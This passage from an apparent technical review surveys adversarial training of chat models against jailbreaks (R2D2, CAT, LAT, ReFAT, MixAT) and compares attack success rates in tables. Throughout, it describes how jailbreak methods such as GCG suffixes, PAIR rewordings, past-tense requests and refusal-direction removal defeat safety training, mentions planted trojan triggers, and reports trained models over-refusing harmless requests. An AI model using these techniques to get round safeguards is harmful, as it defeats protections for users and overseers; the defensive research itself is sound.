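Each step of PGD changes every pixel of an image. GCG changes only one token per round, so it needs at least 20 rounds to replace a 20-token suffix, and each round requires running the model on hundreds of candidate suffixes. Jain and colleagues compare the 513,000 language model runs in the GCG attack they tested with one to five gradient computations for an image attack, and they describe text attacks as needing five to six orders of magnitude more computation. Counting runs understates the difference, since one run of a chat model takes far more arithmetic than one run of a small image classifier.

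Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one GCG attack on a seven-billion-parameter model. A very short training run on a model this small, with 500 updates and eight new attacks for each, would need 4,000 attacks. Finding them would occupy one A100 for almost eight weeks.

### R2D2 and its pool of unfinished suffixes

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, avoids starting each search from nothing. One update changes the weights only slightly, so a suffix that nearly worked before the update is a good starting point afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues took this idea from fast adversarial training for images. Their procedure is:

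1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases, each with an attack prompt and the opening of a harmful answer as its target.
2. Draw eight cases at random and run five rounds of GCG on each against the current model, continuing from the prompt stored in the pool.
3. Update the weights using the away and toward losses on those eight cases, plus an ordinary training loss on a collection of harmless conversations.
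4. Keep the improved prompts in the pool and return to step 2. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Over 500 updates, this takes 20,000 rounds of GCG. Searching from scratch for every attack would take two million, at the usual 500 rounds each. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

The method saves compute by using weaker attacks. Counting resets, the run covers about 500 different cases, so each case gets only about 40 rounds of search on average. Most of the attacks are therefore far less optimized than a finished GCG suffix, although the search keeps adapting them as the model changes.

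Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B in early 2024. GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, the most resistant models until then. The benchmark's full results differ slightly from these figures and also include Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without R2D2.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
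|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| GCG, suffix optimised on several Llama 2 and Vicuna models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 trains on a separate prompt for each case, but it also blocked nearly all the universal suffixes, as expected of a model that resists request-specific attacks.

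PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. R2D2 resisted these fluent attacks only slightly better than Zephyr and far worse than Llama 2 Chat. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack. Later tests support this conclusion, since requests rephrased in the past tense beat R2D2 almost every time.

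Zephyr is a poor control, however. Its developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, so it complied with about 65% of harmful requests even without an attack, compared with 14.2% for R2D2. Part of R2D2's gain must come from learning to refuse at all. Comparing R2D2 with a model trained on the same refusals but without any attacks would show how much the search added.

On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The loss looks modest, but MT-Bench doesn't test for over-refusal.

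### Sharing one trigger across a training set

A universal attack can also save computation, because one search can supply the attack for many training examples. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* tries this with a small classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In each round, a search finds three-word triggers that make the classifier label negative reviews as positive. The program then puts these triggers in front of training reviews and trains the classifier for up to five more passes through the data. One hundred rounds took about two hours.

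According to the abstract, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The 12% figure matches a separate experiment, in which the search could use only grammatical triggers. In the training experiment, the undefended classifier scored 3% under attack and the best adversarially trained one scored 49%, so the improvement was larger than the one reported in the abstract. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 82% to 84%.

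But with two possible labels, random guessing would also score about 49%. The best classifier was trained only on reviews with triggers, and mixing in unaltered reviews gave 33%. Results also varied a lot from round to round, so the difference between the two versions may be partly due to chance.

This task is much easier than protecting a chat model because the classifier is small, the trigger is short, and a negative review is still negative no matter which three words come before it.

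### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

An attacker can use a longer suffix than any the defender trained on. Matching the attacker's length in training would take more memory and time for every extra token. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments that training suffixes need only grow in proportion to √M to resist suffixes of length M.

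Their theorem concerns a much simpler problem than chat. The prompt is a list of N worked examples, each a vector x with d entries and a number y, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. Within a prompt, every y comes from the same hidden rule y = w·x. Each prompt has a different w, so the model must infer the rule from the examples. The model is a single attention layer without its usual nonlinear step.

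The attacker adds M extra examples after the real ones and may shift each extra x by a distance of up to ε, which makes it inconsistent with its y. If training used M_train such examples and the attack uses M_test, the average squared error satisfies

$$\text{error}\;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where O(d) means at most a constant times d. The lengths appear only in the last term, which stays the same if the attack becomes four times as long and the training suffixes twice as long.

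Training on corrupted examples shrinks the weight the model puts on everything in the list, roughly in proportion to 1/M_train². The squared error depends on the square of that weight, so it shrinks roughly as 1/M_train⁴, while the attack's contribution grows only as M_test². M_train therefore needs to grow only as the square root of M_test to keep the error from rising.

The weight can shrink drastically, depending on the setting. Suppose that d = 20, N = 40, the entries are independent with unit variance, and the attacker can shift each extra example by √20, about the typical length of an example. A weight of 1 would give the right prediction on average. Fu and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.66 after ordinary training and 0.02 after adversarial training with 20 corrupted examples. The adversarially trained model resists the false examples by nearly ignoring all examples, including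 the true ones.

A model that always answered zero would be completely robust, and its average error would be of order d, like the first term of the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a robust model is useful or has stopped using its prompt. Attack success rate has a similar limitation, since it can be low both for a careful chat model and for one that refuses everything.

The proof also simplifies the problem. It analyses training on an upper bound of the real loss, assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt, and lets the attacker aim for any wrong number, whereas GCG aims for a particular opening phrase. The theorem is a reason to try short suffixes on real models, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

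Fu and colleagues then ran the experiment on five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, using a toward loss and a utility loss, and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On all five models, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, the square root of the attack suffix length divided by the training suffix length, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes.

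These correlations support the direction of the theory's predictions more than the square root itself, because many other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training suffix length might fit about as well.

The correlation was clear on only some of the models for two other suffix searches, GCQ and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time. On Llama-3-8B the correlation for GCQ was zero, although training still kept the success rate at or below 50%. Two further suffix attacks almost never worked on the trained models, so length made little difference to them.

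Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes: PAIR and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction.

| Length of training suffixes (tokens) | No training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, Vicuna-7B (hours) | – | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepInception success, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
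| PAIR success, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR success, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Training with suffixes of only five tokens made PAIR much less successful, and longer suffixes did not consistently reduce its success further. For these models, going beyond 20 or 30 tokens adds hours of training and does little to improve robustness against other kinds of attack.

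Training also made the models less useful. Fu and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the trained models' answers won about half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003's. Davinci003 is an OpenAI model from 2022 and was already a weak baseline in 2025.

### Model size and the balance between attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether models become more robust simply by getting bigger, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their experiments turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. A program can then score attacks without a judge, and even the smallest models can do most of the tasks.

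Model size alone did not reliably predict robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to attack. Mazeika and colleagues also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they used GCG to find a separate ten-token suffix for each of 200 new examples and added the attacked examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and with further rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness,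 but more computation overall because each round required more.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For each model, a plot of the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales is close to a straight line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. An attacker who doubles computation when the defender does will therefore succeed more often, for every model size they studied.

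The lines for larger models are more favourable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and the main evidence for it comes from spam classifiers.

The comparison also depends on how many attacks the attacker needs. In one spam experiment, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation on each email succeeded half the time. Adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the original computation reduced the success rate to below 10%. That training used as much computation as ten attacks, so an attacker who searches separately for each email uses more than the defender after ten emails. A universal suffix would let the attacker reuse one search on many emails, but Howe and colleagues didn't test universal suffixes.

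Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random suffixes helped small models resist GCG a little but did much less for large ones, which suggests that weak attacks that need little compute can't replace the search.

Robustness also depended on where the attacker inserted the string. Large models trained on suffixes kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, while small models kept less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Much of what these models learned therefore applied only near the end of the prompt, even though the attacks came from the same search.

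### Whether the cost of search protects the defender

Search is slow for attackers too, as Jain and colleagues argue, but an attacker needs far fewer searches than a defender. At 20 minutes per attack, search is a serious obstacle to a training run that needs thousands of attacks, but a very small one to someone who needs a single suffix. Someone who copies a universal suffix, like the one Zou and colleagues found for Llama 2, doesn't need to search at all. An attacker can also wait until the model is finished.

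The compute required for search matters least when the model's weights are public. As Jain and colleagues note, someone who has the weights can train the refusals away and doesn't need an adversarial prompt. If the weights are secret, the attacker can't compute gradients and has to find a suffix on another model, which often fails to transfer. The compute requirement therefore protects closed models most, and only against attackers who can't find a working prompt online or write one by hand.

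Some defences deliberately try to make suffix search harder. *Snare* (2026) trains a model to do this and reports that GCG never succeeded against it, even when the budget rose from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds and the attack was adapted to the defence. However, the attack's loss kept falling slowly, and a search with a different loss might still succeed, as IRIS did on Llama-3.

### Cheaper searches since 2023

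Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that much better text optimisers would make the security of language models more like that of image classifiers, with attacks and adversarial training both becoming easier. Searches have come to need less compute since then, but they still need far more than attacks on images.

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) describes changes to GCG that outperformed the original on three models. On the Llama and Mistral models, the new search tested 20 candidates per round, compared with GCG's usual 512. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports 18 to 20 seconds per attack on models of seven and eight billion parameters, compared with the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues needed. But the 2025 attack optimises only one token and adds it to a prompt written by another language model, so the two times are for different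 tasks.

*Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several other ways to save computation, such as changing more than one token per round. Its own method removes tokens that contribute little to the suffix. AmpleGCG, another method it lists, trains a language model on successful GCG suffixes to generate new ones quickly. AmpleGCG was one of the two suffix attacks that almost never worked on Fu and colleagues' trained models, so a defender can't assume that a fast attack is a good substitute for a slow one.

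Together, these savings reduce the original gap of five or six orders of magnitude by one or two in particular settings. The basic method has changed little. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) still uses a GCG-style search for each suffix, and improves the results by running several short searches and continuing the most promising ones.

Training on searched suffixes is therefore practical for small models, where R2D2 and the runs by Fu and colleagues each took less than a day. For larger models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still calls adversarial training computationally infeasible, partly because of the repeated token search. Most recent methods avoid that search by attacking the model's internal vectors with PGD, but He, Lin and colleagues estimate that an eight-step attack of this kind still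 accounts for about two thirds of the computation in training.

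## Adversarial training with perturbed embeddings and hidden states

Attacking a model's internal vectors avoids GCG's repeated checks of token swaps. A training program can keep the words of a harmful request fixed and shift the vectors that represent them in small gradient steps, as PGD does with pixels, to make a harmful answer more likely. Nobody could type the resulting input, so the main question is how well the training carries over to real prompts.

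### How CAT works

In CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, Xhonneux and colleagues apply PGD to the embeddings of a harmful request. One update of the model goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 examples, of which about eight are harmful requests and the rest ordinary conversations.
2. Look up the embeddings of each harmful request. Compute how the log-probability of the harmful answer changes with every entry of every embedding.
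3. Move each entry by a fixed step α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. If the total change to a token's embedding is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
4. Update the weights, using the toward and away losses on the altered requests and the utility loss on the ordinary conversations.

With E(x) for the embeddings of request x, h for the harmful answer and Π for the shortening, one round of the attack is

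$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(h\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

For a request of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, every round adjusts 81,920 numbers at once, whereas GCG replaces one token.

The perturbation radius ε, as a fraction of the average embedding length, was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, although Xhonneux and colleagues' list of settings gives 0.3 for CAT on the last two. These radii are small compared with the distance between two perpendicular embeddings of average length, which is 1.41 average lengths, or 28 times a radius of 0.05. The ball of radius ε around one token's embedding will therefore normally contain no other token's embedding.

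CAT also saves memory in the outer minimisation by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the frozen one. If the thin matrices are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, they have about 131,000 entries in total, or 0.8% as many.

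### What CAT costs and how well it works

One CAT attack takes ten forward passes through the model and ten backward passes, which compute gradients. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes to refresh one GCG suffix, about 128 times as many in total. For the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO, their variant with a preference loss. By the same count, R2D2 needs about 708 times as many as CAT.

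The reduction in computation for the whole run is probably much smaller in practice. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, but Mazeika and colleagues described 500 updates with eight attacks each. By the latter description, R2D2 needs about 10 million passes, roughly 19 times as many as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT. Running times also suggest a smaller reduction. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports 128 hours of A100 time for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT, for models of the same size.

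The table gives attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests, with scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, as a measure of usefulness.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
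| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 |

CAT used no adversarial suffixes in training, yet it sharply reduced GCG's success rate on all five models. It was much less consistent against PAIR, which rewords requests. It made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini, and on Mistral-7B PAIR still succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests.

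With 40 requests, each answer changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The PAIR figures also depend heavily on who runs the attack. When Dékány and colleagues tested the published Zephyr model trained with CAT, they got the same 5% for GCG as the original tests, but 42.5% for PAIR instead of 10%. For R2D2, they measured a PAIR success rate of only 7.5%, while Xhonneux and colleagues list 60%.

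Xhonneux and colleagues also tried to reduce the search's computation further by taking a single step of length equal to the radius ε. On Gemma, CAPO with one-step attacks lowered GCG's success rate to 7.5%, no worse than with ten steps. This is surprising because image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested one-step training on only one small model and only against GCG.

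Another check, impossible with ordinary prompts, was to remove the limit on the size of the change to the embeddings. Without that limit, the attack broke every trained model, so the models had not become robust merely by making their gradients useless to an attacker.

### Attacking hidden states

An embedding is only the first of many vectors that a model computes for each token. Every layer produces a new one, called a hidden state, and the later ones tend to represent more abstract properties of the text. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed to attack these states in the hope of triggering failures for which nobody has found an input. If f is the part of the model below the chosen layer and g the part above it, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

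$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Many of the altered states could not arise from any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the search covers failures that a search over inputs would miss. Training on these states can also make a model resist states that will never occur. To reduce that risk, they keep the altered values between the lowest and highest values in the current batch.

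Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks. They tested held-out attacks on classifiers, unwanted text, and trojans (hidden triggers planted by tampering with the training data), but not jailbreaks. On images, LAT gave clearly better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks than training on altered pixels did. On a text classifier, it was only about 1% better than training on altered embeddings. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, LAT removed trojans better than embedding attacks did on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method strengthened the trojans. The results were sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

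Sheshadri and colleagues adapted LAT to defend against jailbreaks by aiming the training attack at a specific harmful answer. They perturb the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt positions. They also perturb the embeddings in the same run. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after training with the toward and away losses but no perturbations, and 0.9% with perturbations added. The losses alone therefore accounted for most of the gain against GCG. The perturbations mattered most against PAIR, which rewords requests. Its success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with the losses alone, but fell to 3.3% with perturbations. General knowledge scores fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

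This result conflicts with the finding by Xhonneux and colleagues that preference training without attacks gave no protection against GCG. The two teams used different models, losses and harmful answers, any of which could explain the conflict.

Llama-2-7B-Chat trained this way matched or beat a version trained with R2D2 on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that framed the request as a question about history, much like the past-tense attack.

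They also applied LAT to five models with planted triggers, which are universal attacks built into the model. The defender knew roughly what bad behaviour to expect but not the trigger. Ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove the triggers. On one model, a program that scores the safety of answers gave an average of −10.1 with the trigger present before either training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after preference training with LAT. LAT brought a large improvement on all five models.

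### Training without the refusal direction

LAT searches for a new perturbation for every request. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) instead use the same perturbation for all requests, which is to remove the refusal direction from the hidden states. This is a kind of universal attack on hidden states. IRIS uses the same direction to find better suffixes.

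Yu and colleagues first tested whether jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. They measured how successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks shift the model's hidden state at the end of the user's message. All four types shifted it away from refusal much more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the successful attacks stopped working. This shows that the attacks depend on suppressing the refusal direction, which the shifts alone could not establish.

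Their evidence that removing the direction is close to the worst possible perturbation is weaker. They compared removal with 99 random vectors of the same length, and it did more damage than nearly all of them when the directions came from the last few layers. But a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is seldom useful to an attacker, so a perturbation found by PGD would have been a harder and more relevant comparison.

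The training method, ReFAT, uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to recompute the direction at each layer after every four updates. It then removes the direction from the model's hidden states on some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The loss has a toward term and a utility term but no away term. Yu and colleagues tested the methods on 400 requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. The last column of the table gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

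| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusals without attacks | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 2 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,572 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 22 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

ReFAT defends about as well as CAT and LAT against GCG and better against PAIR, and it uses roughly a ninth as many passes. On Mistral-7B, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%, while CAT lowered it to 45.7%. Only someone who controls the model's internals can remove the refusal direction directly, so the fourth column matters mainly for models with public weights.

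ReFAT also seemed to cause little over-refusal. The trained Llama-3 answered 97.6% of 100 requests from XSTest that sound risky but are harmless. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest examples, so the result may not hold for other kinds of harmless requests.

Some GCG suffixes still beat ReFAT by making the model reply in Italian or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that a direction computed from ordinary English requests doesn't capture refusal in other kinds of language.

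### Why robustness to altered vectors might carry over to text

The embedding ball contains almost no real text, so resisting every point in it does not imply that a model will resist the prompts an attacker could write. CAT's success against GCG therefore needs another explanation.

The refusal direction may help explain why training on perturbed embeddings also protects against other attacks. Suffixes, rewordings and handwritten jailbreaks look different, but they shift the model's hidden state in the same way. PGD on embeddings probably finds the same weakness, since it also searches for whatever makes a harmful answer likely. A model that learns to refuse despite this shift would then resist it whichever attack caused it. This can only be part of the explanation, because the Llama-3 model trained with CAT still gave harmful answers 36.5% of the time when Yu and colleagues removed the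 refusal direction.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG across versions of Gemma trained with different settings. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what just four models would give, and all the models came from the same method and the same starting model.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) analyze adversarial training on embeddings mathematically. They start from the simplified problem that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length, in which a one-layer model reads N worked examples (x, y) and predicts the y of a new x. They add an embedding step that multiplies each x by a matrix W before the model uses it. In training, the attacker shifts each embedded example Wx by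 up to ε. In testing, the attacker shifts the original x of the last M examples by up to ρ, to represent an attack on the text.

Let σ₁ to σ_d be the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches its input along different directions, and let σ_min be the smallest. Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

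A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller, so training on shifted embeddings gives a better guarantee against shifted inputs.

This is because a larger ε makes the model rely less on the examples. With the same 20 dimensions and 40 examples as in the suffix-length calculation, and a W that leaves lengths unchanged, Fu and Wang's solution lowers the weight on the examples from 0.66 without attacks to 0.58 when ε is 0.1 and 0.05 when ε is 1. Like the suffix-length theorem, this theorem doesn't show that the robust model is still useful.

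The theory also understates how hard it is to go from vectors to text. Multiplying by W turns any small shift of the input into a small shift of the embedding, so weak input attacks lie inside the ball used in training. But swapping one token for another moves the embedding far outside that ball. Although the theorem makes it plausible that the two kinds of robustness are linked, it doesn't explain why a radius as small as 0.05 is enough for a chat model.

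### A regulariser suggested by the theory

The bound also depends on how evenly W stretches its inputs. Suppose W has four singular values and ε is 1. If all four are 1, the sum divided by the denominator is 4/2, or 2. If they are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, it is 18.06/1.06, or 17. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss,

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix. They call the method ER-CAT and tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, trying each attack prompt five times. They used four suffix searches (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN) and two attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, DeepInception and PAIR. Usefulness is the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of Davinci003, the weak baseline that Fu and colleagues also used. Each cell gives the result for CAT and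 then for ER-CAT.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% / 16.4% | 7.8% / 16.0% | 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% / 7.6% | 12.2% / 16.2% | 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% / 15.6% | 13.4% / 4.6% | 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 3.8% | 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% / 16.8% | 15.2% / 13.6% | 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% / 16.0% | 4.4% / 3.6% | 41.8% / 40.4% |

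Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT. The gain is clearest on Llama-2, where all six attacks succeeded less often and the win rate hardly changed. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT made the models more useful but somewhat less robust. On Llama-3.1, it lowered the win rate by 16 points and improved robustness against GCG and PAIR by only about one point, while BEAST succeeded more often (9.0%, against 4.4% with CAT).

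The penalty may not have caused these differences. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial loss at 0.5 for CAT but only 0.1 for ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on two models. Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients, but the same result would be expected if the penalty did little. Running CAT with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects.

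All twelve adversarially trained models in the table had lower win rates than the originals. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% with CAT, a much greater loss than its MT-Bench score in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests suggested.

### Rewordings outside the ball

CAT's perturbation ball keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it leaves out most rewordings, however large the radius. Hu and colleagues describe this as one of two separate errors in adversarial training. Training may fail to find the worst change near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the prompts that people actually write. PGD on embeddings reduces only the first error. In their view, the second error is why adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it.

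Dékány and colleagues found that CAT protected Llama-3-8B much better against GCG than against PAIR. It cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, while PAIR's was 67.5% before training and 70% after. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%. Studies by Yu and colleagues and by Fu and Wang found larger drops in PAIR's success with CAT on Llama-3 models, so the size of the gap depends on the training settings and on how the attack is run.

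MixAT moves the ball to a different place. A language model first rewords each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and PGD then perturbs the embeddings of the rewording. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the attack set is

$$\{\,E(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The attack starts from a reworded request in half the training batches and from the plain request in the other half. Generating the rewordings costs less than a dollar for a whole run.

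Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if any of six attacks, or the plain request itself, gets a harmful answer. The table shows the share of 40 requests that were broken and the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the trained models still answered. The original models answered at least 98% of the harmless requests.

| Model | Broken, no defence | Broken, CAT | Broken, rewordings only | Broken, MixAT | Harmless answered, CAT | Harmless answered, MixAT |
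|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Training on rewordings and training on embedding attacks protect against different attacks. On Zephyr, training on rewordings alone reduced the success rate of new rewordings of the same kind to 2.5% but left GCG's success rate at 55%. Alternating between rewordings and embedding attacks on the plain request reduced the share of broken requests to 22.5%. Applying the embedding attacks to the rewordings instead reduced it to 15%, so combining the two worked better than alternating between them, though the difference is only three of 40 requests.

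MixAT makes models much more robust, but three of the four models trained with it refused more than half of the harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues describe this as the best available trade-off. An earlier, easier test missed much of the problem. The published Zephyr model trained with CAT answered 99% of the 40 simple requests written by Xhonneux and colleagues, such as how to bake a cake, but only 50.8% of the XSTest requests.

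GCG remained the strongest attack on most of the MixAT models. Starting a tenth of the training attacks from GCG suffixes cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took almost eight times as long. The training attacks must also be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance against the original Llama-3, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

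Training Zephyr on two A100s took four hours with MixAT and six hours and 40 minutes with CAT. MixAT made fewer than half as many updates as CAT, but each one took longer.

### Cutting the remaining computation

Even when adversarial training searches over vectors, the search takes more computation than the weight updates. He et al. reduce the computation for both in models that classify text. For the updates, they freeze the whole model and train a small correction to the hidden states at one layer, which has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. The correction needs to cover the last 20 tokens of the input. On the smallest model, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the correction covered all 20 tokens and 61% when it covered only the last one, because attention carried the effect of the other attacked tokens past the correction.

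They search for the perturbation by running PGD on a copy of the model with some feed-forward units removed, then apply it to the full model. They score each unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and drop the lowest-scoring quarter. With this rule, GCG's success rate on the smallest model rose only from 26% to 33%, but it rose to 95% when they dropped a random quarter and to 89% when they dropped the lowest-scoring half.

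Together, the two changes reduced computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT that updates all the weights. The results below are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, full LAT | GCG, reduced method | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
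| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

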